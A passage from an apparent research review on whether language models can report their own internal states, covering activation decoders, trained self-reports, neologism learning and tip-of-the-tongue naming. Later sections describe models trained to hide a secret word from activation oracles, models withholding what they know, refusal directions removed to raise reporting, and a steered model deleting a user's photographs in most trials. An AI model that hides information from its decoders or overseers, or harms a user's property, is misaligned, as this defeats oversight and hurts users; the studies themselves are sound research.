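|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) | 40.1 |
| Patching outcomes | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0 |
| Effects of a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9 |

The copy beat the different model every time, but its advantage in describing features seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Llama 3 8B, an earlier release whose activations closely match those of Llama 3.1 8B, described the newer model's features just as well (77.0). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a map between the two models' activations. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B described the base model's features better than the base model itself did (57.1 against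 43.5).

The activation also contributed less than one might expect, since a copy of Qwen3 that never received it still got 59.9% of the patching questions right from their text alone.

None of the three question types has an amount as its answer. The researchers could have measured how far each replacement shifted the output, but they trained the models to report only whether the answer changed and what it became.

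Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to state amounts. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are, and an observer can check whether they are right. The models contain many small networks called experts, and in each layer a router sends every token to a few of them. Geiping asked the models which expert the router ranked highest for a given word, what probability the model had given to the next token, how uncertain its prediction was, in bits, and from which layer onward its top prediction stayed the same.

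The models learned to answer most of these questions in ordinary conversation. They learned to name the leading expert but not to state its share of the routing weight. They did learn to report uncertainty in bits, so the difficulty was not with reporting quantities in general.

Training changes a model's weights and therefore the internal states it is supposed to report. An answer recorded before training may describe a state the model no longer has, and the model can then improve only by guessing from context. Geiping avoided this by taking each answer from the same run that trained the model, and by giving less weight to answers that were easy to guess from the word alone. Where the internal states changed during training, the reports mostly matched the new states.

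### Accurate reports without training on reports

Self-reports can also become accurate when the training examples contain none. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, including a Gregor Samsa who was buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as price and noise, and chose the option with the higher total:

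total = Σ pᵢ aᵢ

Here pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and aᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The training data contained only the options and the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the five weights.

At step 1,000, the weights that best explained the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but at only about 0.25 with the weights it stated. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

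A lack of words can't easily explain the poor reports at step 1,000, because the question and the scale were the same throughout. The model could already use the scale before this training, when its stated weights agreed moderately with its choices. At step 1,000, the information behind its new choices apparently did not reach its reports.

The location of that information seems to matter. When the researchers removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer, they found that the preferences lay five to six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers. When they trained all its layers, the model made good choices but gave poor reports. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but still poor when they trained only later layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model's existing mechanisms for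 putting things into words can use only information that is available early enough.

They also estimated how much each fine-tuned component contributed to choices and to reports. Across 32 pairs of models, the two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reports therefore seem to depend on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, a model that silently simulated some choices and worked out the weights from them would also use the same components.

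The setting is narrow because the preferences follow a simple formula and are a lasting part of the fine-tuned model, whereas a position on a curve can change with every token. The effect is also unreliable. In Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the choices. Of 15 training set-ups for two sizes of Gemma 4, only some of those using the 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports.

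### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Fine-tuning can give a model access that it previously lacked. Neologism learning keeps the existing weights fixed and adds new words to the vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained its embedding, a single vector. Each training prompt ended with a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new word, and was paired with an answer that had the intended property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the vector so that the word made such answers more likely.

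The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. To test its definition, they put the definition into the prompt in place of the word and measured the effect on Gemma's answers:

gap closed = (result − usual result) / (result in training examples − usual result)

A score of 100% means that the answers had as much of the property as the training examples.

| Property | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
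|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma had never been given a definition of any of these words, but it described the answers produced by the word for wrong answers as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

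Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that work as synonyms for models but look odd to people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word for one-sentence answers, wrongly describing "lack" as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

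Other odd synonyms may come from the way training began. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the long definitions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Those answers could themselves show the property, so Gemini may have described the answers' style rather than Gemma's account of the word. Hewitt adds in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can define words learned in this way.

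### A new word for a curve

In an earlier position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for concepts that models have and people lack. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any such concept, but say the description could be too long for regular use. They also argue that a useful word is neither too general nor too specific. For example, people would hardly ever need a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table.

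Giving every position on a curve its own word would have the same problem. No published experiment seems to have trained a word for a position on a feature manifold, so the comparison below is an analysis of what different vocabularies could convey about a circle of 100 positions.

| Vocabulary | New words | Position | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for each range of ten | 10 | to within ten positions | not given |
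| One word for each position | 100 | exact | not given |
| One word plus a number, such as "~arc 37" | 1 | exact | given, if the reader knows that 0 follows 99 |

In the last case, "~arc" identifies the curve and the number gives the position on it, given a shared scale. A surface would need one new word and two numbers.

Several experiments suggest that models can combine new words with modifiers. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma never kept to these ranges with "ensure" but often did with the new word. But they tested only the two ranges used in training, so the model may not have learned to handle other numbers.

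Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B the word "~kidmode" for answers suited to children. The model's explanations became more technical as the request changed from "~kidmode" to "not ~kidmode" to "anti-~kidmode". They interpret this as evidence that the word marks a position along an axis, but they give examples rather than measurements. Combining new words worked poorly. Adding "~short" to the request reduced the share of the gap that "~kidmode" closed from 69% to 23%.

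Image generators offer finer control. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) takes the difference between the embeddings of "person" in "a young person" and "an old person", then adds a chosen multiple of it to change a person's apparent age. One direction is enough for age, but a circle needs two:

e(θ) = e₀ + cos(θ) · a + sin(θ) · b

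Researchers could train the three vectors e₀, a and b on some angles and test the resulting words on other angles. This would show whether the model can follow a position it is given, but not whether it can report one.

To report a position, the model must also be able to write the new word, which the original method does not allow. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) solves this by training an output vector for the word alongside its embedding. It also trains the word on questions such as which of two texts contains more of the property the word names.

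The model scores a new word by multiplying its final activation by the word's output vector, so training that vector is much like training a linear probe. A hundred new words for a hundred positions would amount to a hundred probes. With "~arc 37", the model would have to express the position using its existing output vectors for digits. If it did this correctly for positions absent from training, that would be good evidence that it already had access to the position.

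A person who had not learned the new word would still not understand it. The model could define it, but the definition might make sense only to models, much as "lack" conveys brevity to two models but not to most people. A successful plug-in test shows that words can convey the concept to a model, so researchers would need to test separately whether those words also convey it to people.

### Translation or self-knowledge

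If researchers fine-tuned a model until it correctly reported the angle of its activation on the weekday circle, a sceptic could object that it had only learned to translate activations into numbers. Its reports would be a useful measurement, like a probe's, but would not show that the model knows anything about its own geometry. The results for feature descriptions support this objection, since a closely related model learns to describe the target's features just as well as a copy of the target does.

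Geiping accepts part of this objection and distinguishes trained reports from introspection. His definition requires a report to change with the internal state, but not to come from a mechanism that monitors that state, so a model could meet it with a parallel calculation that reaches the same answer. In one of his tests, two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences decided which was selected. The model usually named one of the two, but did no better than chance at naming the selected one. It may have been estimating the routing rather than reading it, or the difference may have been too small to read.

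One reply is that people also learn to report their states through training. As Geiping notes, they calibrate their sense of where their limbs are by looking at them, and the sense is still their own. On this view, it matters whether the report now depends on the model's state, not how the model learned to give it. Atkinson and colleagues' results also answer part of the objection, because their model had no examples of reports to imitate.

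This reply works better for values than for similarity structure. A model could report 103° without being able to say that the days form a circle, just as a person can know where their arm is without knowing anatomy. The training labels would also reveal much of the geometry. If researchers label Tuesday 51° and Wednesday 103°, the model can learn from the labels that the two days are neighbours.

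Nonsense names would avoid this problem. For example, researchers could train a model on text like Jerpelea's, in which eight hidden states form a ring, then teach it an arbitrary name for each state and ask which states are neighbours. The model might still answer from the order of the states in the text. To check, they could swap two states in its activations and see whether its answer changed.

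The sceptic is right about the embedding. Researchers could train a model to list the coordinates that contain its weekday circle, but the information would come entirely from the training answers, because a rotated copy of the model would learn the same list from the same answers.

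## Telling a lack of words from a lack of access

Suppose a line of text has reached 43 characters, and a model reports only that the count is in the forties. To give the exact number, the model first has to represent that number in an activation. That information then has to reach the processes that write the report, and those processes have to put it into words. The last digit could have been lost at any of these steps.

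### The chain from value to sentence

Call the value V, the activation X, the state available for reporting A and the sentence Y. They form a chain:

V → X → A → Y

If each step depends only on the result of the one before, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; A) ≤ I(V; X)

Here I(V; Y) is the information that the value and the sentence share. As in Ji and colleagues' chain from experience to report, no step can restore what an earlier one lost, so the total loss is the sum of three separate losses:

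H(V) − I(V; Y) = [H(V) − I(V; X)] + [I(V; X) − I(V; A)] + [I(V; A) − I(V; Y)]

A bad report shows how much information was lost in total, but not at which step. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally likely, specifying the exact count takes 7.2 bits and specifying a range of ten takes 3.9. The three imaginary models below all answer "in the forties", and each loses 3.3 bits at a different step.

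| Bits in the activation | Bits available for reporting | Bits in the sentence | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | Representation |
| 7.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | Access |
| 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 | Wording |

A correct report may not come from the activation it describes. A model that still has the line of text in its prompt could count the characters again and answer correctly without using that activation. Researchers can rule this out if the report changes when they change the activation but leave the text as it is.

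The inequality also counts information that a particular reader can't use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear probes:

usable information = lowest average loss without the activation − lowest average loss with it

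The loss is −log P(correct value), and the minimum is over all predictors in the family. Computation can increase this quantity. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing adds no information but can make existing information easier to use. A decoder can therefore state something that the target model could not, and this does not violate the inequality.

A lack of access can mean that information arrives in a form that the later layers can't use. On the weekday circle, with the days numbered from Monday as 1 to Sunday as 7, the angle determines whether a day's number is odd or even. But no linear probe on the circle's two coordinates can separate the odd days from the even ones, because they alternate. A network that first identifies the day can separate them easily. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about highly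 nonlinear encodings in general.

### The case for words

A model writes by choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its text loses any difference too small to change its choice, however well the model represents that difference internally. In the best example, from Ferrara, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer whether or not its activations had changed, but stated lower confidence after a real change. Some information about the change had evidently reached the output, and a question with a finer scale recovered it. Numeric mood ratings similarly lose detail when a model settles on one digit.

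Words can also fail the reader, as with Gemma's synonym "lack", which conveys brevity to two models but not to most people.

The case for a lack of words is weaker for quantities, because numerals can be as precise as necessary. Even where numbers don't help, suitable words often exist. People agree fairly well about some concepts that models can't pass on to each other. One sentence is also enough to describe the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, but Haiku described the method taught in school instead.

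### The case for access

The strongest evidence for a lack of access comes from a test in which the model could pick the name of the state from a list. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 worked on neutral tasks while the experimenter injected a direction that earlier researchers had linked to pain. The models then had to identify the change by choosing from pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Qwen2.5 32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials.

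The pain direction still affected the model's behaviour. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials, compared with 16–29% under a sadness direction of the same length. In all the models, a linear probe applied just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. With a small set of extra weights trained on 80 tasks, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported the condition correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. The word "pain" was therefore sufficient, and the information was present where the report began.

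This evidence has two weaknesses. The trained reporters named at most 6% of injected directions that were absent from their training, so training may have created access to specific directions rather than unlocked access the models already had. "Pain" may also be a poor name for the direction. Under its influence, Llama completed sentences with words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never with words for physical pain. But a wrong label wouldn't explain why the models also failed to report that anything had changed. In 107 of 108 conditions, the smaller models reported a change no more often than their altered text alone would explain.

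In a second example, from *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50–70% of the time, while linear classifiers applied to their activations were right 94–99% of the time. Other probes estimated each number's size with a typical error of 2.3% on these simple prompts and 19% for numbers in scientific papers.

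Vocabulary can't be the problem here, because the model only has to repeat one of two numbers in the question. In the same study, models also compared numbers in the same notation without errors. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples, whereas each model saw only one worked example, which may explain some of the gap. Two models almost always named the second number, whatever its size. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so the models could learn to answer correctly with the words they already had.

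Yuchi and colleagues also found that models answered better when probes could read the numbers more accurately in the first three layers. They suspect that information available only in later layers arrives too late to be used in the answer. Atkinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a model's preferences.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Researchers can test the same value in several ways and compare the results.

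| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A decoder states the value in plain words, but the model doesn't | Words are sufficient, so the model lacks access, can't produce the words or is unwilling |
| The model's behaviour depends on the value, but it can't choose the right description from a list | Lack of access |
| The model can choose the description but not write it | A problem with production |
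| The model reports the value once researchers remove a learned refusal | Unwillingness |

Letting a model choose from a list removes the need to find the right words, but the options have to be close enough together to test for precise access. Choosing correctly between 10, 40, 80 and 120 characters shows access to at most 2 bits of information, and a model could do it with only a rough idea of the count. Choosing correctly between 42, 43, 44 and 45 requires knowing the last digit.

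### What a decoder can say that the model does not

Bazzani and Mossing found the first result in the table. Qwen3 8B judged a blogger's age group, a book's period and a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. They chose attributes that help a model predict text but that an assistant probably never learned to state. They used 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays by speakers of nine languages, and they removed documents that gave the answer away.

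The descriptions covered only four to eight places in each text. The same model did the reading both times, so the difference can't be due to a better reader. Ordinary English was evidently enough to convey these attributes.

The decoder may still have inferred some of the attributes itself. Šekrst and Geld stress that the verbalizer interprets an activation, and that its text can't establish whether the description is accurate. The comparison also doesn't explain why Qwen didn't state the attributes. Bazzani and Mossing describe them as knowledge that a model "can't or won't state", which allows for either a lack of access or unwillingness.

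They suggest three possible reasons why information is missing from the descriptions themselves: it may not be in the activation, mentioning it may not improve reconstruction, or the decoder may not have learned to report it yet. The first may apply to age, because neither longer training nor a better decoder improved the results, and age was harder to infer than the other two attributes, even for Claude Opus 4.8.

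### A decoder with a blind spot

A decoder can also fail when both the information and the word are available. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026) describes 20 versions of Qwen3 8B that each hid one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". The researchers trained activation oracles on these models and on the original Qwen, then asked each oracle for the hidden word. The table gives results for models trained only to hint at their word without saying it.

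| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle in the last group tended to be worst at naming the word that had been present throughout its own training, although the researchers had expected it to specialize in that word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse.

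A linear probe could still read the hidden word from the oracle's own late activations far more often than the 20% expected by chance, but the oracle's output scores often ranked the word low. Removing the fine-tuned changes from layers 18–23 restored more of the word's probability than removing them from other layers. The loss therefore occurred between the oracle's internal representation and its output. The differences between oracles were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the study covers only one base model. Still, a decoder's failure to mention something is weak evidence that words can't express it.

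### Choosing a name without producing it

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it but would recognise it at once. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for a similar pattern, using 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese. A model counted as failing when the right word appeared in none of 21 attempts.

When given a definition of "unilateralism", for example, Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried, and when they told it that the word began with "u", it wrote the word in all 20 samples.

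The models recognised most of the words they couldn't produce, but recognition alone is weak evidence. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong word that partly fitted the definition, the models still chose that word in 28–41% of cases. They could evidently work out a plausible option from the definition. Hints gave better evidence:

| After 21 failures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
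| Another 20 samples without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

With the hint, the model might retrieve a stored word or search for any word that fits both the definition and the letter, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. In either case, the word was in the model's vocabulary, but the model failed to produce it without the hint.

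Asking the models which kind of failure had occurred didn't help. They could reply that the word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. Xia and colleagues found that models were about equally likely to give the tip-of-the-tongue reply for words they could recognise and words they couldn't (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.75–1.50).

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for the missing names in activations. Qwen2 0.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini read descriptions of 200 concrete nouns, with the noun left out of each description. The models failed to name 65, 33 and 39 objects respectively while still matching each of those names to its description in a list of four.

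Across all the nouns, the activation after a description was much more similar to the activation for the right name than to those for ten comparable names. The average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the right name always comes first, reached 0.76–0.91 in the best layers, against 0.27 by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then matched failures with successes on features such as word frequency, giving 15, 30 and 34 pairs. The similarity scores did not differ significantly between failures and successes.

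A second measure did find a difference. Copying a description's activations into a prompt without a description made the right name more likely, but the increase was about 5 to 12 times smaller for the failures. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name was reduced but not absent. This result may still overstate how much a single activation holds, because the method copied activations from every word of the description. Copying only the last activation, halfway through the network, had almost no effect. The failures may therefore come from both a weaker representation and trouble producing the name.

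### Unwillingness

A model can also withhold information that it has the words to report. The models that hide a secret word do this by design, and ordinary assistants may learn something similar when they are trained to deny having thoughts or feelings.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests this in Gemma 3 27B by removing a direction linked to refusals. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. If the model had merely become more willing to say yes, it would have done so equally often when no concept was injected. However, removing the direction could also have changed which information reaches the report.

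The researchers also started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, so the model only had to name the concept. This tests whether the model can name a concept separately from whether it will claim that one is there.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes signs of detection that appear in middle layers and fall sharply in the last ones. This pattern alone doesn't show that a model is unwilling to report what it detects. Training against unusual claims could cause it, as could a scarcity of such claims in ordinary text or a habit of answering "no" to unfamiliar questions. The study did not test these explanations.

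In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, unwillingness seems a poor explanation for Qwen2.5 7B's failure to name pain. Extra weights that removed the trained denial of feelings made the model report "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90–96% of answers to one version of the question, even when nothing had been injected, but it still never named pain. Removing the option of answering "nothing" did not help either, and the probabilities of the possible answers showed no hidden preference for pain.

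For an angle or a character count, researchers could ask about the same value in two ways. "How long is this line?" is an ordinary question, but "What count does your activation contain?" may trigger a learned denial. If changing the activation changes the first answer accordingly, and the second answer is a refusal, the model has access to the count but may have learned not to describe it as its own state.

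### Value, similarity structure and embedding

In the studies of decoders and naming, the answers were all labels, such as an age group, a secret word or a noun. Even ages and dates were in broad categories. No experiment required a position on a curve or the curve's shape, but the same tests could be adapted for each of the three targets.

The model can give the value as a numeral, so a lack of words is mostly not a problem. Researchers could change Haiku's count from 43 to 80 without changing the text, then check where it breaks the line, what count it states and which count it chooses from 43, 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. If the line breaks follow the change but neither answer does, a lack of access is likely, though the model may have recounted the text instead. If it chooses 80 but can't state it, the problem is producing the answer. A hint that the number starts with 8 could help, but only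 11 counts from 1 to 150 do, so a guess would be right 9% of the time.

The similarity structure is also easy to put into words, but it is harder to access, because the activation for Wednesday is a single point and doesn't contain its distances from the other six days. A model would have to compare several activations or have some other source of information about its own geometry. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, so identifying one takes 8.5 bits of information, and a model that recites the calendar order provides none of that information.

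Researchers could use the proposed experiment in which Tuesday and Friday trade places to test access to this structure by also asking the model to choose its own arrangement from a list. They would have to leave enough other information for the model to tell the two days apart, or it would read one as the other. If its similarity ratings followed the new arrangement but it still chose the calendar order, it would be using the structure without being able to report it. Writing out the new order correctly would be evidence of access, unless the model had inferred it from its earlier ratings.

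Models fail to describe the embedding because they lack access to it. Words are enough in principle to list all 8,000 numbers, but a model and its rotated copy would give the same list even though their planes differ. Hints, forced choices, and removing refusals from both models in the same way can't change this. The argument doesn't apply to an outside decoder with fixed weights, because rotating the target model changes the vector that the decoder receives.
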